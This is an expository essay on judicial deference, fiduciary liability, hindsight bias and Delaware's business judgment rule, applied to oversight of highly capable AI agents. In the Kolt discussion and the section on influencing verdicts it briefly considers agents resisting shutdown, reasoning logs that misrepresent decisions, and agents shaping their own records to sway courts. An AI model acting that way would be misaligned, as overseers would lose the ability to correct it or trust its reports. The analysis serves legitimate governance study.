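# Judicial deference to expert decision-makers and the limits of after-the-fact legal review

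## What after-the-fact legal review does and what it needs

In after-the-fact review, a court decides, once harm has occurred, whether the defendant acted lawfully and, if not, what the defendant must pay. Much of the law on skilled work takes this form. Judges don't supervise board meetings or surgery, but if shareholders lose money or a patient dies, someone may sue, and a court then decides whether the directors or the surgeon did what the law required.

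The people who decide lawsuits usually know much less about the work than the people they are judging. Courts largely cope through deference, which means letting another's decision stand without deciding whether it was right. Velasco, in *Fiduciary Judgment Rules* (2021), quotes a US appeals court that in 1982 called after-the-fact lawsuits "a most imperfect device" for judging companies' decisions. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement, make this problem harder. Courts already decline to second-guess human experts, so it is unclear how far lawsuits can discipline agents that are more capable than any human expert.

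Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who hands market research, product design and investor forecasts to a team of AI agents without overseeing them. One agent may scrape websites against their terms of service, and another may write forecasts that amount to fraud. In practice, such agents comply with the law or break it whether or not they are legal persons.

### Fiduciary duty as deterrence

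Economists and lawyers analyze delegated work as a relationship between a principal and an agent. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, has discretion, and usually knows more than the principal. Directors act for shareholders in this way, and lawyers for clients. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, argues that an agent may be tempted to favor his own interests when the principal cannot fully observe how he uses his discretion.

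Several obvious fixes work poorly. The principal could write detailed instructions, but nobody can foresee every contingency, and tight instructions waste the expertise the principal is paying for. Monitoring the agent is difficult because a principal who lacks the skill to do the job often lacks the skill to check it. Pay that depends on results helps only partly. In Sitkoff's example, a real estate agent earns a 5 percent commission. An extra $100 of effort would raise the sale price by $1,000, but the agent would collect only $50 of that and so has no incentive to make the effort.

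The law's answer is fiduciary duty, which it imposes on people who hold this kind of discretionary power over someone else's affairs. It has two main parts. The duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit and not for his own. The duty of care requires the competence and attention that the role demands, and courts measure it against a reasonable person in like circumstances. If the principal hired the agent for special skills, the comparison is with a reasonable person who has those skills. (An agent without human peers would leave a court with nobody to compare it to.)

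Sitkoff argues that these duties work by deterrence. The agent acts freely, the principal scrutinizes the act afterwards, and the threat of having to pay for a breach induces the agent to behave well. Sitkoff builds on Easterbrook and Fischel's *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), one of the two papers behind the prevailing economic theory of the subject. In a 1982 article, Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that the fiduciary principle "replaces prior supervision with deterrence", and compared it to criminal law, which punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who walks into a bank.

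Legal review probably affects behavior through more than deterrence. Velasco points to the moral language judges use to describe fiduciary duty, and to evidence that people often obey the law simply because it is the law. This influence doesn't require a lawsuit, but it only works on people who care what judges think.

Replacing supervision with liability depends on a court being able to check later what the principal lacked the skill to supervise. Unlike the principal, the court knows how things turned out and can compel people to hand over documents and testify, but it doesn't know any more engineering or medicine. In Burdett v. Miller, a case that Sitkoff uses as an illustration, a federal appeals court imposed fiduciary duties on an investment adviser partly because he claimed expert knowledge whose use his client could not monitor. A judge or jury then has to assess how the adviser used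 that knowledge, which the client could not do.

### The five steps of a successful suit

A few procedural terms come up throughout. In a US jury trial, the judge decides questions of law, and the jury, a panel of lay citizens, decides disputed facts. In English civil cases, juries are rare and the judge normally decides both. A trial court hears the witnesses and gives judgment, and an appeals court reviews that judgment for error, usually from the written record. A judge gives summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the parties have no real dispute of fact and the law favors one side. A standard of review is the rule for how closely a court examines a decision by a lower court, a government agency, a company's board or another decision-maker.

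These stages affect what a claim is worth even if no trial happens. Bainbridge (2004), in *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine*, observes that when courts examine the merits of board decisions instead of declining to hear the complaint, more claims survive summary judgment, so the suits settle for more.

For the threat of liability to deter, a suit has to get through all five steps from the harm to a penalty.

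1. Someone notices the harm. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sees an advantage of liability in its use of what victims know. Where finding out about the harm takes effort by the state, regulation or taxation may do better.
2. Someone traces the harm to the agent. Shavell's example of a hard case is pollution whose origin nobody can pin down. AI agents add another, because they can create further agents to do part of a task, as Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out.
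3. The plaintiff obtains the evidence. In the US this happens mainly through discovery, the procedure by which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.
4. The plaintiff persuades the court that the conduct fell short. Under negligence, which is liability that depends on a finding of too little care, Shavell notes that a court must work out both how much care the defendant took and how much would have been best. Strict liability, under which even a careful defendant pays for the harm it causes, spares the court that inquiry.
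5. The plaintiff collects a sanction that matters to whoever controls the conduct. A defendant who cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. One remedy is vicarious liability, which makes a party with some control over the defendant pay.

Cost is a problem at every stage. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Nobody sues if the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, even when a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would have prevented it.

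Economists studied the second and fifth steps long before AI agents existed. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability gives a weaker incentive when the responsible party might escape suit or be unable to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, added administrative costs as a fourth factor in deciding which tool works better. In the 1983 model, the party that creates the risk knows more about it than the regulator does, and liability gives that party a reason to act on its knowledge. Under a negligence rule, however, liability keeps this advantage only if the court can later work out what the better-informed party should have done. If it cannot, the knowledge problem moves from the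 regulator to the court, at the fourth step of the lawsuit.

### Missing information and the expertise gap

Failures at the third and fourth steps can look the same to an outsider, because either way the plaintiff loses for lack of proof, but they need different fixes.

In another of Sitkoff's examples, a homeowner's real estate agent has found no buyer. The homeowner lacks the information to tell whether the agent was lazy, the asking price was too high or the market had slumped. With the agent's call records and the prices of similar houses, the homeowner or a jury could probably work it out.

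In an example from Kolt, a company hires an outside engineer but lacks the knowledge to determine whether the engineer complied with the safety standards. The company could have every drawing and calculation and still be unable to tell. This is an expertise gap, the difference between what a decision-maker understands and what a court, or in this case the client, can evaluate even with all the facts.

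AI agents may well reduce the first problem. Kolt notes that designers can make agents log their actions automatically, and that developers can read the intermediate reasoning an agent writes out before a decision, although this text may not accurately reflect how the agent reached it. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats an AI system's internal risk assessments as potential evidence too. In negligence cases, courts sometimes consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the loss. They normally have to guess at those numbers, but a system that recorded its own estimates would have supplied them.

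But records help only a reader who can assess them. An agent may produce thousands of words of reasoning for each action, more than a user can keep up with. A court that received the estimates would still have to decide whether they were sound. When a court lacks the expertise to judge a human engineer's work, another engineer normally explains it as a witness. If the agent is more capable than every human expert, no human witness can fully explain its work.

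### Four reasons for deference

Courts defer to decision-makers for various reasons, not only because they cannot follow the subject. These reasons are best documented for the business judgment rule, under which US courts leave alone the honest, informed decisions of directors who have no conflict of interest. Velasco collects the arguments that judges and scholars have given for the rule, and four of them matter well beyond company law.

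One reason for deference is that courts lack competence. Judges readily admit this, and Delaware's supreme court has called courts "ill-fitted" to judge appropriate degrees of business risk. Another reason is hindsight, because a court reviews the decision only after it has turned out badly, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. A third reason is that the law gives the decision to someone else. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, has a statute that puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, so a judge who substitutes a better business plan is doing the board's job.

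The remaining reason for courts to defer is that society wants directors to take risks. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a director could lose their position and, if courts are strict, their savings. A director who fears liability for every failed venture will choose safer ventures than diversified shareholders want.

Lambert (2011), in *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, thinks this last reason is the main explanation for deference to directors. Lambert argues that courts routinely second-guess doctors' good-faith treatment decisions despite not being medical experts, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why they treat directors more gently. This seems to show that incompetence alone does not produce deference, though it does not show that courts judge medicine well or unaided. In malpractice cases, they rely heavily on other doctors to tell them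 what competent treatment looks like. Courts may be willing to review decisions in a field they do not understand because they can borrow a standard from people who do.

Of the four, only the lack of competence grows directly with the agent's ability. Hindsight distorts judgment of a mediocre decision-maker as much as of a brilliant one. Legal authority to decide has to come from a legislature or a contract, however intelligent the agent is. Lambert's argument about risk assumes a manager with a salary and a career to protect. An AI agent has neither, though the company that answers for it might still be too cautious.

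So a precedent's value as evidence depends on why the courts deferred. If courts leave directors alone because they cannot tell a careless merger from an unlucky one, the leniency of company law is useful evidence about whether a court could judge a more capable agent. It is much less useful if they do so mainly because shareholders want bold directors.

### Kolt's argument about AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, published in the Notre Dame Law Review, Kolt argues that each of the three conventional ways of controlling an agent is poorly suited to AI agents.

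Incentives are meant to influence an agent before it acts. Bonuses and penalties rely on self-interest, but robots "don't necessarily care about money", as Kolt notes, quoting the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. A developer could perhaps build an agent that did care, but it would then have its own interests to set against its principal's, which is the conflict agency law exists to contain. Kolt adds that incentives address motivation, whereas harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, as when a customer service agent gives a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question. That point should weaken as agents improve. If an agent is better than any human expert, incompetence is a less likely explanation for the harm it causes, and people will find that explanation harder to check.

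Monitoring happens while the agent works. Kolt expects it to be expensive when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale, and sees something circular in asking people to check systems built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and monitoring only identifies problems.

Enforcement comes last, and Kolt divides it into ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as loss of reputation. Shutting down an agent may be disruptive where much depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Fines, prison and loss of reputation do not obviously deter an agent that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Making it value freedom would be worse, since it would then have a reason to avoid being shut down.

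Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to the premise, arguing that AI agents are software and engineers can restrict them in ways that no employer can restrict an employee. Much of what an agent does online passes through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, and these can limit what it can do. They also think software agents can be monitored better than people can. This answers some of Kolt's worries well, especially those about missing information and about actions that a designer can rule out in advance. It helps less with a permitted action that calls for judgment. A spending cap can block an order for a thousand pizzas, but a court reviewing an investment within the cap still needs a way to tell whether it was careless.

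Penalizing the company that builds or deploys the agent also partly addresses the difficulty with penalties. Companies care about money, and Kolt cites an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. But Kolt's discussion of enforcement mainly concerns termination and sanctions, which belong to the fifth step. A separate problem arises earlier, which is whether a court can judge the agent's conduct at all. Even a large fine deters carelessness only if the court can recognize it.

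## How a court's errors change the incentive to take care

A court can discourage carelessness even if it makes a great many mistakes in recognizing it. Potential defendants have an incentive to take care as long as carelessness costs them more on average than care does.

### The deterrence formula

Suppose an agent can take a precaution or skip it. Without the precaution, an accident causing harm H happens with probability p1. With it, the probability falls to p0. After an accident the victim sues. The court imposes liability with probability q1 if the agent was careless and q0 if it was careful, and a liable agent pays H. The rate of missed liability is therefore 1 − q1, and the rate of wrongful liability is q0. Carelessness costs the agent p1·q1·H on average, while care costs p0·q0·H plus the price of the precaution. An agent that minimizes its expected costs takes the precaution if the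 price is below

(p1·q1 − p0·q0)·H

Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of harm from p1 = 0.10 to p0 = 0.02, and the harm is H = 100. The precaution is then worth (0.10 − 0.02) × 100 = 8 to society. How much the agent will pay for it depends on the court.

| Court | q1 | q0 | Most the agent will pay for care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errorless | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Usually right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 |
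| Coin-flipping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Fully deferential | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A court that makes no errors creates an incentive of more than 8 to take care, because a careful agent doesn't pay even for the 2 of expected harm that its care fails to prevent. The extra incentive is harmless as long as the court requires only precautions that are worth their cost. An agent that skips a precaution costing 9 is then not negligent, because the precaution would prevent only 8 of expected harm.

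Surprisingly, the agent will pay up to 4 to be careful even when the court decides by coin flip and its verdicts carry no information about care. This is because only an accident can bring the agent to court, and a careful agent has a fifth as many accidents. Full deference produces no incentive to take care, so on this narrow measure it does worse than judging at random.

Rearranging the formula separates two sources of the incentive:

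q0·(p1 − p0)·H + p1·(q1 − q0)·H

The first term is the reward for having fewer accidents, and the second is the reward for faring better in court after one. For the court that is usually right they come to 1.6 and 6, and for the coin-flipping court to 4 and 0. An expertise gap shrinks the second term. It leaves the first alone unless the court responds to its own ignorance by deferring, which lowers q0 as well. So Shavell's argument that liability puts the better-informed party's knowledge to work partly survives an ignorant court: the agent has to know which precautions prevent accidents, but the court doesn't. (Strict liability sets q1 and q0 both to 1 and gives an incentive of exactly 8.)

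Random verdicts are still undesirable, because the agent skips precautions costing between 4 and 8 that are worth taking. Careful agents also pay for half the accidents they still have, and both sides pay lawyers to argue a case that chance will decide.

### Which errors matter, and what accuracy is worth

*Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (Png 1986) is an early source for the point that both kinds of error weaken the incentive to take care. Missed liability lowers the damages that careless agents expect to pay, and wrongful liability reduces the protection that care provides. The two effects can differ in size. In the example, ten more missed verdicts in every hundred reduce the incentive by 1, while ten more wrongful ones reduce it by only 0.2, because careful agents rarely end up in court. The ratio of the second reduction to the first is p1 to p0, so the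 two effects are nearly equal for precautions that barely reduce the risk.

*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof, roughly "more likely than not" in English and US civil cases, may give the strongest incentive for good behavior even though it does not minimize judicial errors. On this analysis, civil-law countries may require more proof because they care more about avoiding error for its own sake.

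The value of a more accurate court depends on the cost of care. If care costs 3, even the coin-flipping court induces it, and a more accurate court would change only who pays after an accident. If care costs 6, the agent takes care under the court that is usually right but not under the coin-flipping one. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, discusses accuracy together with the precision of the law, meaning how finely a rule distinguishes between kinds of conduct. A finer rule does little good if the court cannot tell the cases apart, or if the agent cannot predict how the court will apply it.

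Larger awards can strengthen the incentive to take care, and raising them seems easier than improving judges. Doubling damages under the coin-flipping court raises the incentive from 4 to 8. Hylton and Miceli (2004) trace the idea of multiplying damages by the reciprocal of the chance of punishment to Jeremy Bentham, but they find that this simple multiplier does not carry over to civil suits. There the size of the award also affects how many people sue, and litigation is costly enough that the best multiplier may be one that effectively bars many claims. Craswell (1999) likewise finds that dividing the harm by the probability of punishment is generally the wrong rule under two of the penalty systems compared in *Deterrence and Damages*. Larger awards also raise what careful agents pay and may drive some of them out of useful activities, which is a reason to consider subsidies alongside damages,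 as Png did. Under full deference the incentive is zero, so multiplying damages does not increase it.

### Uncertain standards and excessive caution

Treating care as a yes-or-no choice hides another effect. Schwartz (1998) explains in *Legal Error* that negligence law requires the socially best level of care without specifying what that is, so potential defendants face a standard they cannot predict. Craswell and Calfee (1986) found that this uncertainty has two opposing effects. Some careless people escape liability, which encourages carelessness. But taking a little more care also lowers the chance that the court will find fault, which gives people a reason to take more care than is worthwhile.

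Even if the court is usually right, as before, a careful agent expects to pay 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.4. This is the probability of an accident, times the probability that the court wrongly imposes liability, times the damages. Suppose an extra check would reduce the probability of an accident only from 0.02 to 0.019, preventing 0.1 in expected harm, but would persuade the court never to impose liability. The agent would save the full 0.4, so it would buy the check for 0.3, three times the expected harm it prevents.

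Whether people take too much or too little care depends largely on how unpredictable the court is. If verdicts vary only slightly around the right standard, a little extra care almost eliminates the risk of liability, so people tend to take too much. If verdicts are close to random, extra care does little to reduce that risk, and people tend to take too little.

### What removes the incentive

So far we have assumed that every accident leads to a lawsuit and that every losing defendant pays in full. In practice, the incentive is multiplied by the chance that someone notices the harm, the chance that someone traces it to the agent, and the share of the damages the agent can pay. If each of these is one half, only an eighth of the incentive remains, and the 7.6 falls to 0.95. Even a court that made no errors would create an incentive of only 1.25, so better judging cannot make up for the loss.

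The loss is worse if carelessness also hides the harm. Suppose a careless agent keeps poor records, so victims can trace only one in ten of the accidents it causes, while a careful agent logs everything, so victims can trace all of them. The coin-flipping court now costs the careless agent 0.5 on average and the careful agent 1. The incentive to take care is negative, so the agent does better being careless even if care is free.

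An agent can also spend money to influence the verdict. Suppose a careless agent facing the usually-right court can spend 2 on favorable records and skilled argument to reduce its chance of liability from 0.8 to 0.1. Its expected cost drops from 8 to 3, including the 2 it spent. The agent now gains from taking care only if care costs less than 2.6, although care would still prevent 8 of harm. The cheaper persuasion is, the less care the agent takes. This also limits the result about coin-flipping courts, since random verdicts deter carelessness only if the parties cannot influence them. An AI agent that is more capable than every witness and writes most of the records itself might need to spend little to influence verdicts.

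### Effort the court cannot see

An honest agent may distort its work too, by doing more of what a court can observe and less of everything else. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model this for a government agency whose regulations an overseer, such as a court, can only accept or strike down. The overseer can see some of the agency's work, such as the hearings and the written record, but perhaps not whether the scientific analysis was sound. Observable and unobservable effort both improve the regulation. The agency wants a good regulation but finds the work burdensome, and each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

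The overseer cannot observe quality directly, so it infers quality from visible effort. If the agency's preferred amount of work would not win approval, the agency adds visible work until it does. The extra work makes further effort more burdensome, so the agency cuts back on work the overseer cannot see.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. The quality of the regulation is four times the sum of the square roots of visible and invisible effort, and the agency's cost is half the square of its total effort. Left alone, the agency puts 1 unit into each kind of effort, for a quality of 8. If the overseer insists on 1.86 units of visible effort, the agency reduces its invisible effort to 0.64, and quality rises to about 8.66. The same total of 2.5 units, split evenly, would have produced 8.94.

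So oversight here improves the regulation, but the agency spends more effort than necessary. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that, in general, a regulation the agency reworks to satisfy the overseer is always better than the one it would have issued otherwise. They also find that the inefficient effort required sometimes leads the agency to abandon a regulation that both sides could have preferred to none. The agency has no reason to hide its work in this model, because an overseer that could see everything would let it allocate effort sensibly. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore recommend improving the overseer's expertise or making disclosure easier, and see less value in compelling disclosure.

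I would not carry the reassuring half of this result over to a much more capable agent without checking its assumptions.

The model assumes that the agency and the overseer share basic values, and that the overseer knows how effort affects quality. If a court instead overrated impressive paperwork, it could approve work that was worse than before. The distortion can also reverse if visible and invisible effort strongly reinforce each other, because visible work then makes invisible work more productive.

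A negligence suit has one advantage over this kind of review. Because a suit arises only after an accident, careful work that a court cannot see still reduces the risk of being sued by preventing accidents. The first term of the rearranged deterrence formula represents this incentive, which is as strong for invisible effort as for visible effort.

### Judging when the outcome is known

Everyone who judges the agent's care already knows that harm occurred, which can bias their judgment. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which underlies one of the courts' reasons for deference, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

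Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight in a simulated negligence case with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each heard a tape, about half an hour long and accompanied by slides, on a city's new drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Some participants heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had gone without one and a flood had damaged a bakery.

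At the hearing, 6 of 25 participants (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57 percent) found the city liable for not hiring one. The participants were students deciding alone, and those at the trial heard nothing about the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the gap.

Kamin and Rachlinski infer that potential defendants will respond by spending too much on safety. The deterrence formula suggests a narrower conclusion. If the chance of a flood is 5 percent and 57 percent of juries would impose liability, the city's expected liability without an operator is $28,500 a year, far less than the operator's salary. Hindsight bias pushes negligence toward strict liability, but a defendant that pays only for the harm it causes still has no reason to buy a precaution worth less than its price. Defendants would overspend only if something else added to the pressure, such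 as legal costs, damage to reputation or the unpredictable standards that Craswell and Calfee studied.

*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) studied punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. Citizens eligible for jury service watched a videotaped summary of an environmental lawsuit against a railroad. As in the earlier result, judgments were harsher in hindsight, which makes it hard to attribute that result to the use of students.

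Judges show hindsight bias in some tasks. In an experiment that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published in 2001 and reprinted in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), 165 judges read about a prisoner who appealed against a court's penalty for filing a baseless claim. Each judge learned one of three outcomes of the appeal and then said which had been most likely. Of the judges who read that the appeals court upheld the penalty, 81.5 percent chose that outcome, compared with 40.4 and 27.8 percent of those who read about the other outcomes. Across the three groups, the shares of judges who chose the outcome they had read about added up to 172 percent, when they would have added up to 100 percent if knowing the outcome had made no difference.

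In a later experiment, knowing the outcome of a search did not significantly change judges' rulings. The judges considered a case in which a police officer smelled what seemed to be methamphetamine in a parked car. Some decided whether to issue a search warrant, and others decided whether to admit the drugs and gun found in a search without a warrant. In the warrant group, 23.9 percent found sufficient grounds for a search, compared with 27.7 percent in the other group, a difference well within chance. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, report the same result from a series of such experiments and suggest that the judges were following case law instead of estimating probabilities. This is encouraging for well-established legal questions, but judges reviewing a novel engineering decision have no comparable body of precedent to follow.

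Knowing the outcome can also bias experts in the field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. A Dutch experiment from 2023, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors. The supervisors gave the same diagnostic reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient.

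Some of this severity may be justified. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that bad outcomes can be real evidence of bad decisions. In the base example, harm is five times as likely without care. If one agent in ten is careless, an accident should therefore raise the estimated chance that this agent was careless from 10 to about 36 percent. This reasoning does not support the anesthesiologists' judgments unless worse care also makes an injury more likely to be permanent.

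Attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had mixed results. In a third version of the drawbridge case, the judge warned participants about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made little difference, with 56.0 percent finding the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent without it. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the techniques that had worked elsewhere required people to state reasons why other outcomes could have happened, not just imagine those outcomes. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports more promising results from an instruction to jurors. The Jury Expert examines another proposal, which is to split the trial so that jurors decide on liability before they hear about damages. This can delay their learning how severe an injury was, but jurors in a negligence trial will nearly always know that someone was hurt.

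## The business judgment rule: reviewing loyalty and process instead of the decision

US courts rarely ask whether a business decision was good, so company directors are seldom fully exposed to hindsight bias. Under the business judgment rule, judges look at the directors' motives and how they made the decision. Most of the leading cases come from Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears company disputes without a jury.

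### How a case proceeds

When a shareholder sues directors over a decision that went badly, often on the company's behalf, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. The shareholder can rebut this presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith, or gross negligence in gathering information, but not by showing poor judgment alone. If the presumption holds, the decision stands as long as it has some rational business purpose, and Velasco considers it almost impossible for plaintiffs to prove that it has none.

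If the shareholder rebuts the presumption, the directors must prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the process and the price were fair. (Trustees traditionally face a stricter rule that forbids the conflict even if the deal was fair.) The court then examines the decision itself. It hears valuation experts from each side and forms its own view of what the company was worth. Judges who can do this when a director has a conflict could presumably attempt it when no director has one. This supports Lambert's view that judges' lack of expertise does not fully explain the business judgment rule.

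Directors owe a duty of ordinary care, but courts hold them liable only for gross negligence, a gap that Velasco describes as deliberate underenforcement. In the deterrence formula, this puts q1, the chance that a careless defendant has to pay, close to zero for ordinary carelessness.

### The reasons courts give

In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a minority shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued, claiming that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Every other major league team played at night. According to the complaint, Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood around the ballpark. An Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because it could imagine sound business reasons for the policy and saw no sign of fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges said they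 were not ruling that the decision was correct, because that question was beyond their jurisdiction and ability. They also refused to treat the other teams' practice as a standard that the Cubs had to meet.

In Joy v. North (1982), the federal court that called after-the-fact lawsuits an imperfect device gave more practical reasons. A court cannot easily reconstruct, years later, a decision that directors made quickly and with incomplete information. The judges also reasoned that shareholders choose which companies to invest in and want directors to take risks. Even so, they allowed the suit to continue, which was over a bank's loans to a troubled property developer. They wrote that the rule does not protect a prolonged failure of oversight or decisions from which the company could not have gained.

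Most of the reasons in Velasco's collection fit the four kinds of deference described earlier, but two do not.

| Stated reason | Kind of deference |
| --- | --- |
| Judges are not business experts | Lack of competence |
| Judges know how the decision turned out | Hindsight |
| The statute puts the board in charge of the business | Authority lies elsewhere |
| Shareholders bought the stock and elected the directors | Authority lies elsewhere |
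| Shareholders can diversify, while directors who fear liability avoid risk | Encouraging risk |
| Capable people would refuse to serve as directors | Encouraging risk |
| Directors without conflicts want what shareholders want | None of the four |
| Competition and the threat of takeover discipline managers | None of the four |

The last two reasons concern the need for court review rather than how well courts judge. They depend on facts about human directors, who often own shares in the company and care about their next job. Nobody can assume without checking that an AI agent's goals match those of the people it works for.

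### Van Gorkom and the exculpation statutes

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied directors the rule's protection although nobody had accused them of fraud or self-dealing. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, was nearing retirement and wanted to sell the company. According to Justice Horsey's majority opinion, Van Gorkom settled on a price of $55 a share. He had asked for calculations of whether a buyer could finance a purchase at that price from the company's own cash flow, but nobody had calculated what the company was worth. He then took the proposal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, who demanded an answer within days.

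Almost all the senior managers opposed the deal, and the chief financial officer thought the price too low. The board approved it after a two-hour meeting. Its members had no documents and relied on a 20-minute talk by Van Gorkom, who had not read the merger agreement. The outside directors were experienced, since four ran companies and the fifth was a former business school dean. The price was about 45 percent above the market price of roughly $38. The court said that a premium over the market price means little without a valuation of the company, especially as the directors themselves believed the market undervalued the stock. Directors may rely on their officers' reports, but the court required "good faith, not blind, reliance".

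The court found gross negligence without first deciding that $55 was too little, and it left the lower court to determine the company's fair value. An uninformed board may still have made a good decision, so a court that reviews process can wrongly hold directors liable, as well as fail to hold them liable when it should. Velasco reports that commentators widely agree the directors' conduct was not grossly negligent, and that some thought it was not negligent at all.

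The decision alarmed directors and their insurers. The case settled, and according to Gallagher's *New Protection for Corporate Officers*, the buyer helped the directors pay. In 1986 Delaware nevertheless enacted an exculpation statute, section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter remove directors' liability for damages for breaches of the duty of care. The current text in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* also covers officers, except in suits brought by the company or on its behalf. A charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits.

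Almost every company adopted such a clause. Directors of these companies generally pay no damages for a careless process, even a grossly negligent one, so the threat of damages gives them little reason to take care. But these clauses cover only damages, so a careless process can still have other consequences, such as a court blocking a deal before it closes.

### Bad faith and the duty to monitor

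Exculpation leaves shareholders looking for evidence of bad faith, a concept the Disney litigation helped define. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president and dismissed him after 14 months with a severance package worth about $130 million. After a 37-day trial, the Court of Chancery found that the directors had fallen short of best practice but had not breached their duties. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2006, holding that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Bad faith requires something worse, such as consciously disregarding a known duty.

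Many corporate disasters involve no board decision. In Caremark (1996), a healthcare company had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders blamed the directors for failing to notice. The Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. It also said that even a decision a judge or jury considers stupid or irrational creates no liability if the directors followed a rational process or acted in a good-faith effort to serve the company. Stone v. Ritter (2006) later classed failures of oversight as breaches of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot shield directors from damages for them.

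Plaintiffs rarely won such claims, but in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed past a motion to dismiss. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no procedure for managers to report problems. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) summarizes the law as requiring directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central compliance risks.

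A court needs little expertise to enforce this duty. A judge can see without knowing microbiology that food safety is essential to an ice cream maker and that Blue Bell's board never discussed it. If the board had received regular but badly designed safety reports, the shareholders would have had a much weaker case.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Until 2025, a deal that gave a controlling shareholder a special benefit generally faced entire fairness review. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the business judgment rule applied only if a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved the deal. Delaware relaxed this requirement on March 25, 2025, in a law known as SB 21. Many saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were considering leaving the state over recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware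 Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

Most such deals now need only one of the two approvals, though a controlling shareholder who wants to take the company private still needs both. A deal that qualifies has a "safe harbor", which means a court cannot use the conflict as grounds to award damages or undo the deal. A court will also uphold a deal without the approvals if it is fair, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

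Opponents of the amendments argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally restricted the Court of Chancery's powers. Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy on February 27, 2026. The amendments therefore extend the logic of the business judgment rule to conflicted deals, so the court doesn't examine the price if people without a conflict properly approve the deal.

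The first decision on whether a deal met the new conditions went against the company. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) describes the allegations in Dodiya v. Franklin, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands sent his family's investment firm an internal analysis that valued the company at $9.73 a share, when the stock traded at $3.84. His father's investment vehicle bought shares and then bid for the whole company. When the board discovered the leak, it asked him to promise not to share more information. He refused and resigned as chief executive but remained a director, and the board later sent him confidential papers about the sale. Before shareholders voted for the merger at $4.875 a share, the company told them that he had received no information about the sale process since withdrawing from it.

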